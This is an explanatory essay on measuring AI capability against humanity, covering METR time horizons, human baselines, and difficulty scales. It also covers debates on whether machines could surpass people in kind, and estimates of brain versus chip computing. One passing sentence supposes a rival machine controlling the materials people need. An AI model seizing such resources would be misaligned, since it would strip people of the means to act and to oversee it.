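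METR originally found that the longest tasks AI models could complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubled in length about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks were long enough to test it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

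Time is measured on a ratio scale, so a 30-minute task is ten times as long as a 3-minute one. But a model with ten times the horizon isn't necessarily ten times as able, and each tenfold increase in horizon isn't necessarily an equal step in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's earlier set of 228 tasks was for AI, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

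The human times are also uncertain. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that if all the human times were wrong by about as much as one person differs from another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon might then be between 17 and 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single figure. That would not hold if METR had hired better people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

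Some other methods are even more sensitive to who is in the comparison. The discussion of the forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* considers a horizon that depends on where two curves intersect. By this method, Claude Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of only 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks as METR's participants did.

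Horizons also vary with the kind of work. The November update included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures.

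### When a task needs a team

A time horizon compares a model with one person at a time. METR deliberately leaves out work that many people could share. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could finish them in an hour.

Tasks that need several kinds of expert are harder to place. Suppose a statistician, a chemist and a lawyer take a month to prepare an application for pesticide approval together. This could count as a one-month task because it took a month, or a three-month task because it used three person-months. One expert working alone would first have to learn the other two professions, and might take ten years. METR's definition doesn't determine which figure to use, and the highest is more than a hundred times the lowest.

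If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from one working week, they will reach eight billion working years in 2038. That figure would describe one expert working for eight billion years, though it could be mistaken for everyone in the world working for a year. The lone expert could run billions of experiments in sequence and would never have to explain anything to a colleague. Ngo's (t,n)-AGI avoids the confusion by stating time and number of people separately.

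Measuring team tasks would also be very expensive. If a project takes ten experts a year, four attempts take forty person-years of skilled work, and METR would need many such projects to fit a curve.

### Whether a test measures the same thing in a machine

The same test can measure different things in people and in language models, even when the questions and scoring are identical. Repeating twelve digits backwards tests a person's short-term memory. A language model still has the digits in its input when it answers, so a perfect score reveals little about its memory.

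Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) writes this as

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of scores $x$, $w$ is the trait and $v$ is the group. Once we know someone's trait, learning their group shouldn't change what score we expect. A geography exam in English fails this test if some candidates barely read English, because they will score lower than English speakers who know the same amount of geography.

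Researchers can check for invariance by fitting the same statistical model to both groups and comparing the results. When the 2023 paper did this with a personality test, the links between answers and traits differed substantially between language models and people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers must establish invariance before they treat a model's score on a psychological or educational test as equivalent to a person's.

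More recent work supports this. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models personality and risk-preference tests and compared them with large samples of people. They concluded that the models' apparent profiles came mostly from the tests. But these tests have no right answers, and tests of ability may do better. In METR's data, the time people need for a task predicts fairly well how hard it is for AI, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where the relationship is flat.

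How much invariance matters depends on what one wants to conclude. If a machine translates a contract correctly, the client has a good translation however the machine produced it. But invariance is essential when someone uses a score to predict something else, such as whether a system that passed a law exam could run a law office. For a person, passing the exam is reasonable evidence of that ability, because people who pass have usually acquired many other skills too.

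### Choosing the people to compare with

Many benchmarks have no human baseline, and those that do often omit details. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports in a widely used toolkit for testing models on images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated how long people had to answer. If a report doesn't state the time limit, readers can't tell whether people failed because the questions were too hard or because they had too little time.

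*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, includes a checklist for human baselines. Developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how much time they had. They should also report any important differences between the human and AI tests. If a human baseline would be infeasible or uninformative, they should explain why.

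Even with a checklist, we still have to choose which people to compare the AI with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. This is a sensible standard for typical human ability but a poor one for what humanity can do, because hardly anyone in such a sample could design a bridge.

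The choice can reverse a result. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in the relevant subject average about 70%, while the leading models it cites scored 85–88%. The other human scores below are calculations that assume the test divides evenly among the subjects, people guess among four options outside their own subject, and experts make mistakes independently.

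| Human baseline | Human score | Models scoring 85–88% |
|---|---|---|
| Average person, guessing | 25% | Far ahead |
| One expert answering all three subjects | 40% | Far ahead |
| One expert for each subject | 70% | Ahead |
| Majority of five experts for each subject | 84% | Slightly ahead |
| Majority of nine experts for each subject | 90% | Behind |

The best person in the world would presumably score well above 40%, but nobody has looked for that person. The panels' scores are probably too high, because experts tend to miss the same hard questions. The claim that these models have surpassed "human experts" is therefore true if the experts answer alone, but may be false if they vote.

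Reports of group tests would also need more detail, including the number of people, their qualifications, how they communicated, who divided up the work and how they settled on an answer.

### Difficulty and the world's population

Romero and colleagues propose using everyone as the reference group. They build on *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which provides 18 scales for what a question demands, such as attention, knowledge or reasoning. Each runs from level 0 to level 5 and above. As a rule of thumb, each step up was meant to leave about a tenth as many people able to succeed. Romero and colleagues define difficulty directly from $p$, the share of the world's population that would answer correctly:

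$$L = -\log_B p$$

If the base $B$ is 10, a question that one person in a thousand can answer has a difficulty of 3. In principle, a given level then means the same thing on every scale, so one could say that a system's level of knowledge is rarer among people than its level of reasoning.

Nobody has tested a random sample of the world, so Romero and colleagues had language models estimate $p$. They gave each model a question, a description of the people who had attempted it, and their success rate. They then asked the model to predict the rate for the whole world, allowing for things like age, schooling and language.

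In a test of the method, models predicted the results of a full sample from those of a subgroup. On one set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with roughly 7 points from assuming that the subgroup was typical. On an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren, they were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true results there was 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' own results, so the adjustment apparently made the ranking of questions worse. Extending the method to the whole world is a much larger step, which nobody can yet check.

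The estimates also suggest that the original levels were not equivalent across scales. Each additional level of knowledge reduced the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 5, while each additional level of volume, meaning how much material a task involves, reduced it by a factor of about 32. One person in 130 could answer a level 3 question if it tested knowledge, but only one in 33,000 could if it tested volume. For comprehension, higher levels were hardly any harder. On the scale for understanding other people, higher levels even came out easier, probably because there were too few difficult questions.

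These levels measure how rare an ability is, not how much of it someone has. If schools improved everywhere, the same question would become easier on this scale. As with IQ, the population also sets an upper limit. With a base of 10, a question that exactly one of eight billion people can answer has a difficulty of about 9.9. When nobody can answer a question alone, $p$ is zero and the formula gives no finite difficulty. The scale therefore can't distinguish a question that a team of twenty could answer within a week from one that the whole world couldn't answer in a century.

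## Whether anything could think what humanity never could

In 1900 nobody knew the chemistry of heredity, but people worked out much of it over the following decades. A machine that answered such questions sooner or at lower cost would surpass humanity in speed or efficiency. To surpass humanity in kind, it would have to think something that people never could, however much time they had and however well they organized themselves.

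We can't tell which of these gaps an unsolved problem reflects, because a question that has gone unanswered for a century might be impossible for people to answer or might just take them longer. The case for or against a gap in kind therefore rests mostly on arguments about minds and computers.

### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks nothing could surpass people in kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers, who can explain anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, quotes his answer to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack speed or memory, we can add both with computers, as we have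 long done with pencil and paper. If Rees means something else that no computer could supply, Deutsch thinks he is claiming that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch bases his view on a standard idea in computer science. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that the brain is universal in this sense, so it differs from other computers only in speed and memory. Any technology that makes a machine think faster could also make us think faster.

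Deutsch concludes that people and human-level AI can have the same range of thoughts. He answers the objection that some thoughts need special hardware with the example of someone born without the part of the brain that love requires. That part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the right signals could replace it.

Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, asked whether this applies to everyone. He said that more than a fifth of American adults can't find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, such limits come from what people have learned and want to learn. Patel wasn't convinced, partly because identical twins who grow up in different families have similar IQ scores. But this dispute matters less for humanity as a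 whole, because only some people need to be able to find an explanation.

Deutsch's argument relies heavily on tools. People can always match a machine they are allowed to use, so his claim is easiest to defend when people have access to whatever technology their rival has. It doesn't show that people could keep up with a machine whose owner kept it from them.

### How far eight billion people would get by hand

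Deutsch acknowledges that some calculations would take people longer than the age of the universe. Suppose that a task takes $10^{17}$ simple operations, and that eight billion people share them perfectly, each doing one per second without sleeping. They would need

$$\frac{10^{17}}{8 \times 10^{9}} = 1.25 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 145\ \text{days}$$

A supercomputer that does $10^{18}$ operations per second would need a tenth of a second for a task of $10^{17}$ operations. If each operation depended on the one before, only one person could work at a time, and at one operation per second the task would take humanity about three billion years. Even if people could divide the work perfectly, they would need about 40 million years for $10^{25}$ operations, roughly what companies used to train the largest AI models in 2023.

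But the method matters as well as the speed. One of Deutsch's examples is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Thirty cities allow about $4.4 \times 10^{30}$ trips. If everyone on Earth checked one trip per second, checking them all would take more than a thousand times the age of the universe. In 1962, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that takes only about $10^{12}$ steps for thirty cities. If eight billion people divided those steps perfectly and each did one per second, they could finish in about two minutes.

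The method helped far more than any plausible increase in speed would have, and everyone could use it once somebody had thought of it. A machine might therefore be far ahead of people by having better ideas, even if it did fewer operations. Whether its intelligence would also be different in kind depends on whether people could ever have had those ideas themselves, or could at least learn them.

### Following the steps and understanding the result

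If a machine discovered a theory and people later repeated its whole computation by hand, they would have the theory on paper but might not understand any of it.

A commenter in the forum discussion of Deutsch's book gives the example of the Ackermann function, whose values quickly become unimaginably large. The commenter could probably calculate one of these values with an infinite notebook and infinite time, but this would have little to do with understanding it. Another commenter uses John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. This commenter argues that the person doesn't understand the conversation, even if the rules somehow do. If humanity ran a superintelligence's program by hand, people would similarly be its hardware. They would also have to get the program from somewhere, just as someone who can turn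 the dial of a safe still needs the combination.

Someone else in the discussion defends Deutsch, who doesn't equate explaining with computing. In his book he tentatively treats the ability to explain as a further kind of universality, which people acquired in a single jump. This answers the objection about blindly following steps, but it also weakens his case. The claim about computers, that a brain can run any program, is well supported, but it doesn't imply that a person can understand whatever the program produces. That conclusion requires the separate claim that people are universal explainers, which is much harder to test because nobody can give an example of a thought that no human can have.

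One commenter argues that finite memory also limits which concepts a person can hold at all, so a difference in the amount of memory becomes a difference in kind. Another replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it. But a fact in a notebook is not yet part of anyone's reasoning. A third commenter says that as a small child he could have learned every operation in Boolean logic, the system of true-or-false rules behind computer circuits, without knowing why he was doing them. He thinks he could come to understand anything if someone slowly added hardware to his brain, but that his future self couldn't explain it to him as he is now.

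*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) distinguishes two meanings of "understanding". People understand something in the representational sense if they have an accurate, connected account of it. They understand a theory in the psychological sense if they find it intuitive. They can have one kind of understanding without the other. Ptolemy's astronomy is intuitive, but it wrongly places the Earth at the centre. Quantum mechanics accurately describes particles that are in two places at once, which hardly anyone finds intuitive.

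People could have a machine's theory without ever feeling that they grasped it. It would still be reasonable to say that they understood it if, without the machine's help, they could apply it to new cases and notice when someone had misapplied it, as physicists do with quantum mechanics. If they could only copy out its results, they would be like the person in the Chinese room, who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language.

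### Quality superintelligence

Bostrom takes the possibility of a difference in kind more seriously than Deutsch does. In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo summarize his definition of a quality superintelligence as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom explains the idea by comparing people with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it.

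People with congenital amusia can't recognize or hum simple tunes, though they may be otherwise capable. More time doesn't cure this, and general intelligence doesn't seem to make up for it. There may likewise be abilities that every human lacks and nobody misses, because nobody has ever had them. Deutsch could reply that a device might supply the missing ability, as with love. He may be right, but people would first have to discover what was missing.

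The comparison with animals is only suggestive, because a large gap between two kinds of mind doesn't show that there is another gap above ours. Deutsch thinks that people crossed a threshold when they became able to explain things, and that there are no further thresholds. In the interview he guesses that one could give an ape a human mind by making intricate changes to its neurons. But people are the only species known to have crossed this threshold, and one example is a poor basis for concluding that there are no others.

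AISafety.info argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity, because Einstein "was thinking on a qualitatively higher level". Adding physicists helps only if each has some chance of finding the theory.

Einstein was human, so his discovery of general relativity doesn't show that humanity lacks any ability. Physics students now learn the theory in university courses, which suggests that it was much harder to find than to understand. A theory that the best physicists still couldn't use after years of teaching would be much stronger evidence of a difference in kind.

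### Problems closed to a kind of mind

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), argues that there are probably theories humans can't understand. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. A monkey can grasp some things that a rat can't, and people can grasp some things that a monkey can't, such as what an electron is. McGinn sees no reason to think that this series ends with a mind that can understand every theory. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not.

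McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never think of atoms, because it has never perceived one. It might notice that water freezes and wonder why, but it would never understand, even though the explanation is ordinary. He thinks people are in the same position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. Looking inward reveals our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. A complete theory would also have to explain what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes, and McGinn thinks we can't form the concept of such an experience.

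McGinn's view is a better version of Rees's idea than the one Deutsch attacks. McGinn insists that consciousness has a natural explanation, but says that our kind of mind can't reach it. So something can have an explanation that we can't reach. Deutsch can deny this only by assuming that all explainers can explain the same things, which is the point in dispute.

McGinn's evidence that people actually face such a barrier is weaker. He concedes that a long history of failure is suggestive but far from conclusive, and he cites the philosopher John Locke, who thought that people could never find out what makes matter solid. Modern physics seems to have proved Locke wrong. Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn mostly describes bewilderment, which shows at most that people couldn't find the true theory intuitive. Scientists might still discover it and use it, as they did with quantum mechanics.

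They also point out that some things are unknowable for reasons that have nothing to do with our minds. Nobody can observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe or predict a truly random event. A machine would face the same obstacles, so it would have no advantage over people there.

If McGinn is right, a larger population wouldn't help with a theory that is closed to every human mind. More people can help when their limits differ. A team may also be able to handle a theory too big for any one person, just as Hutchins's navigation crew found the ship's position though no sailor did all the work. Cognitive closure would limit humanity only if neither teams nor tools could overcome it.

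### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach offers a way to reconcile part of Deutsch's view with the idea that machines could surpass us. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he says fast minds, large groups and higher-quality minds differ in direct reach because each is especially good at different tasks. But they have the same indirect reach because each could eventually create the others. For example, a large group that couldn't solve a problem itself might be able to build a machine that could.

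In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines showing someone in 1517 the design of a modern air conditioner. They wouldn't recognize it as a way to cool a house, because they wouldn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Air conditioning was still within the indirect reach of people in 1517, since later generations learned the physics and built the machines, but that doesn't mean they were as good at cooling houses as we are.

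Humanity could be surpassed even if it could eventually do everything a machine can. Someone with an infection needs a drug this week, not in 300 years. Ngo's definition of a (t,n)-AGI sets a time limit for this reason. If a machine did in a year what would take eight billion people a thousand years, Deutsch would still be right that people could do it eventually.

Indirect reach also requires that people survive, keep working on the problem, remember what they learn and have access to the necessary materials. If a rival machine controlled those materials, people might never be able to use an ability they had in principle.

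### Whether civilization is the problem-solver

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, doubts that comparing single minds is useful. His 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* argues against the idea that an AI slightly smarter than people could repeatedly improve itself and soon become far smarter. Chollet argues that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, computers, institutions and other people, so a clever person who grew up alone in the jungle would achieve very little. Even people with exceptional IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world, and he expects much the same of an AI with a superhuman brain. He also argues that if civilization needed billions of people and thousands of years to create AI, one AI couldn't create a better one by itself.

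In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who, much like Weyl, thinks that greater-than-human intelligences are already all around us. If Naam, Weyl and Chollet are right, a machine could outdo every living person and still be far behind humanity as a whole.

Yudkowsky replied that Chollet's argument needs the very strong premise that no single agent can get much further on any problem than civilization has after a lot of effort. Chess computers had already refuted this, and AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, did so even more clearly in 2017. It learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, without studying human games, and went well beyond what people had learned over many centuries.

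He also argues that differences in IQ between people are weak evidence of what other kinds of minds could do, because human brains all share roughly the same design. Even the smartest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that humans can't either.

Yudkowsky's other example, Kasparov's win against the World, is weaker evidence than it looks. He takes it to show that people combine their thinking inefficiently, since one brain beat thousands. But a few dozen people did most of the World's analysis, and the World could have drawn the game until the 54th move.

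AlphaGo Zero refutes the premise that Yudkowsky attributes to Chollet. However, Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the program could practise as much as its computers allowed. Chollet's view is more plausible for subjects like medicine, where nobody can test millions of cancer treatments in three days and knowledge comes from slow experiments and many people's experience. Even there, a machine can start by reading what people have already written.

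Yudkowsky accepts that slow experiments would hold research back. He suggests that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same, progress might be only 50 times faster, because the researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate why a large lead in thinking speed could produce a much smaller lead in discoveries.

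### From coin flips to AIXI

Chollet also denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats random chance when one averages over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that this average is irrelevant because the real world has patterns. He illustrates different degrees of generality with ways to predict coin flips. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession can learn the bias of any coin. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives the next flip this chance of being heads:

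$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

A rule that predicts coin flips only by counting past heads and tails gives heads about a 67% chance after 150 heads and 75 tails. If heads and tails alternate a thousand times, it gives heads about a 50% chance, while a person would be almost certain which comes next. Running the rule on a faster computer, or on a million computers, wouldn't fix this. This is a simple example of a gap in kind, though people, unlike the rule, can change how they make predictions.

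The series has an endpoint in theory. Solomonoff induction considers every pattern that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to shorter programs. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, uses this method to decide how to act. As Genewein and colleagues describe it, AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment and its rewards. After each observation, it updates the probability of each hypothesis and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. It explores when it expects the information to be useful, and stops once it is sufficiently certain.

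The Legg–Hutter score is an average, so AIXI can still lose in a particular environment. A more specialized method may do better on a given set of tests, and AIXI may need many observations to learn what is already built into that method.

AIXI is impossible to build because no computer can carry out its full calculation. Programs can approximate it, and they improve with more computing power, but the simplest versions need rapidly growing amounts of power to improve steadily.

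AIXI outperforms humanity at some tasks that no real machine could do either, so the gap between AIXI and humanity reveals little about how far a real machine could get. Breaking a strong code is one example. Suppose a short program turns a secret 256-bit key into a long string of ones and zeros that looks random. AIXI would soon predict the string, because it considers every possible key. There are about $10^{77}$ keys, so if the code has no weakness, neither humanity nor any machine that fits in our universe could find the right one by trial and error.

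### Limits that apply to every mind

Physics also limits real machines. Genewein and colleagues list several limits, including the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, and the most information that can fit in a given space. Some experiments take a fixed amount of time, and building things takes time and energy. Measurements are never perfectly precise, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather.

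Brains use far more energy than the physical minimum for computation. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A brain uses about 20 watts, enough for about $7 \times 10^{21}$ erasures per second. If each of its $10^{14}$ connections carries one signal per second, that is 70 million possible erasures for every signal. Brains also have constraints that computers can avoid. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that signals take over 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a much smaller one. Bostrom estimates that electronic components can communicate about two million times faster than neurons.

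Physics therefore allows machines to calculate far more than people do, but it doesn't determine what the extra calculation would achieve. As the thirty-city example showed, a thousandfold increase in speed may be useless without a good method, and people who have such a method may not need the extra speed.

The theory of computation sets further limits. No program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and some true statements of arithmetic have no proof within a given consistent set of axioms. Other problems have solutions that would take too long to compute. But those limits often apply to the worst cases, and approximate answers may be easy to find.

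Some of the supposed limits are also only conjectures. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that even the best possible method for solving a basic kind of logic puzzle takes exponentially longer as the puzzle grows. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof that a computer checked. Researchers had based many results on the hypothesis, but a faster method existed that nobody had found yet.

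Yudkowsky argues that something can have limits and still be dangerous. A supernova isn't infinitely hot, but no protective suit would save someone standing near it. According to Genewein and colleagues, it is also hard to tell from the known limits whether a superintelligence could achieve specific things, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain.

The room to surpass humanity probably varies greatly between tasks. A careful child already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. A machine could pick better drugs to test, but if a drug's side effects take ten years to appear, the machine might have to wait as long as people do to be sure the drug was safe. Mathematics involves no such wait, and there is no known point at which its discoveries run out.

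## How much of the world's thinking is done by machines

Companies can keep building data centres, even though some research, such as a ten-year wait for a drug's side effects, can't be sped up. Altman predicts that data centres will soon hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than exists outside them. This prediction is about quantity, so checking it requires a unit that applies to both people and machines.

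Counting sums is a poor way to compare human and machine thinking. If everyone on Earth did one sum per second by hand, a single phone could outpace them all, but only because arithmetic is one of the things people do worst. It is fairer to estimate how much computing a machine would need to do everything a brain does.

### How much computing would match a brain

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and tried to answer this for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. He counted floating-point operations, each of which adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers.

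His main method starts with the signals that pass between brain cells. He puts the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, at $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$, and thinks a typical neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second. Between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ signals therefore cross synapses every second. A simple model needs about one operation to represent a signal's effect on the next neuron, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated:

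$$10^{13} \times 1 = 10^{13} \quad \text{to} \quad 10^{15} \times 100 = 10^{17}$$

Working out when each neuron fires takes a similar number of operations. He thinks learning plausibly fits within the same range, and that other kinds of signalling, many of them slower or less precise, add little. Overall, he thinks $10^{15}$ operations per second are more likely than not enough to match a brain, with less than a 10% chance that it takes more than $10^{21}$.

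Carlsmith also scaled up from the retina, which does the first stage of visual processing. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with $10^9$ calculations per second. The whole brain is 1,000 to a million times as large, depending on whether size is measured by mass, neurons, energy use or something else, so it would need $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$. Scaling up from newer neural networks that predict the retina's signals gives $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ for the whole brain. Moravec left out much of what the retina does, while the newer networks may use many more operations than the job requires. Carlsmith treats the newer networks' figures as weak evidence that his main range is too low, but overall he finds the arguments for lower estimates more convincing than those for higher ones.

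These figures are amounts of computing power that would probably be enough to match the brain, not measurements of what the brain does. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when you can only study a steel one. You might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough without learning whether 50,000 would do. The figures also assume the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. Hardware that matches eight billion brains would therefore be enough to run eight billion programs as able as people, if anyone can write such a program.

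### Chips against brains

Epoch AI measures the world's AI computing power in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it can do $1.979 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that AI companies now use widely. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 has enough computing power for two brains.

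Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and were running about 16 million. Two rough calculations suggest that the total in December 2026 is probably near 40 million. First, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would bring 16 million to about 42 million by the end of 2026. Second, Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment, which hold about 17 million H100-equivalents if they all get as much computing from each megawatt as the five largest do. Epoch AI thinks the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a total of about 38 million. But the share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%, so the total could be between 22 and 57 million.

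The table compares 40 million H100-equivalents with eight billion brains. The last column assumes that capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold each year.

| Operations per second to match one brain | H100-equivalents to match everyone | Brains that 40 million could match | Machines draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | 40 million | 8 billion | About now |
| $10^{15}$ | 4 billion | 80 million | 2031 |
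| $10^{17}$ | 400 billion | 800,000 | 2036 |

Machines now have about 50%, 1% or 0.01% of the combined computing power of people and machines, based on low, central and high estimates for the brain. An H100 does about half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so matching all human brains at 16 bits would take eight billion chips on the central estimate and 80 million on the low one. Nobody knows what precision a program as able as a person would need.

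Because computing power is growing so fast, even a 10,000-fold disagreement about how much the brain computes moves the date by only ten years. But this growth may not last. At the efficiency of today's largest sites, four billion H100-equivalents would use about as much electricity as the whole world generates. Eight billion brains, at 20 watts each, use about a twentieth of that. Growth has already slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

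The chip totals are also rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts most of its estimates within a factor of about 1.5. It counts the operations chips could do according to their specifications, and real performance can differ. But these errors are far smaller than the uncertainty about the brain.

### Words and workers

We could count what people and machines produce instead of estimating the brain's computing power. Matthias Mehl and colleagues recorded several hundred students for *Are Women Really More Talkative Than Men?* (2007) and found that they spoke about 16,000 words a day. If everyone talked that much, humanity would speak about 130 trillion words a day.

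How many words the world's AI chips could write depends on several assumptions. Language models write in tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. As a rule of thumb, each token takes two operations for every parameter the model uses, a parameter being one of the numbers set in training. Suppose that a typical model uses 100 billion parameters, that half of all chips are serving users, and that these chips achieve a tenth of their top speed. Forty million H100-equivalents, which can do about $8 \times 10^{22}$ operations per second, would then write

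$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1 \times 8 \times 10^{22}}{2 \times 10^{11}} = 2 \times 10^{10}\ \text{tokens per second}$$

That is about 1,300 trillion words a day, ten times as many as people speak. If the chips ran at only a hundredth of their top speed, machines would produce as many words as people speak. Machines therefore do much better in this comparison than in the one based on the central brain estimate, though both use the same chips.

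Companies would probably use most of this output, since *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Li found that capacity for running AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, faster than chip counts suggest, because how fast a model runs also depends on memory and the links between chips.

Word count is a bad measure of thinking. A model may write thousands of words while working out an answer that a person sees at once, and a carpenter can spend all morning solving problems without saying anything.

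Employers might prefer to count workers. If each copy of a model writes 50 tokens per second, the same chips could run 400 million copies at once. Working all 168 hours of the week, they would put in as many hours as 1.7 billion people with 40-hour jobs, or nearly half of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. If each copy also worked four times as fast as a person, they would match 6.7 billion workers. But the worker count is meaningful only for jobs that the copies can do from start to finish. A program that only drafts contracts, for example, can't take over the whole job of a lawyer who spends half the week in court.

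### The growth of research effort

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) count only research and measure it by its results. They informally define AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to contribute as much as all the AI systems in the world. Running more copies of an AI system therefore raises the total only if those copies contribute to research.

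"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", a 2025 paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, because the number of researchers rises slowly. It estimates that AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year, since the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold a year and models run ten times more efficiently each year. The paper says that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's. This compares growth rates, roughly 2,400% with 4%, and doesn't mean that machines do 500 times as much research.

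Suppose that people and machines contribute equally to the world's research effort this year. At growth rates of 25-fold for machines and about 4% for people, the total would rise 13-fold next year. The same growth hardly affects the total while machines contribute very little. If they contribute a thousandth as much as people, a 25-fold increase adds only about 2%.

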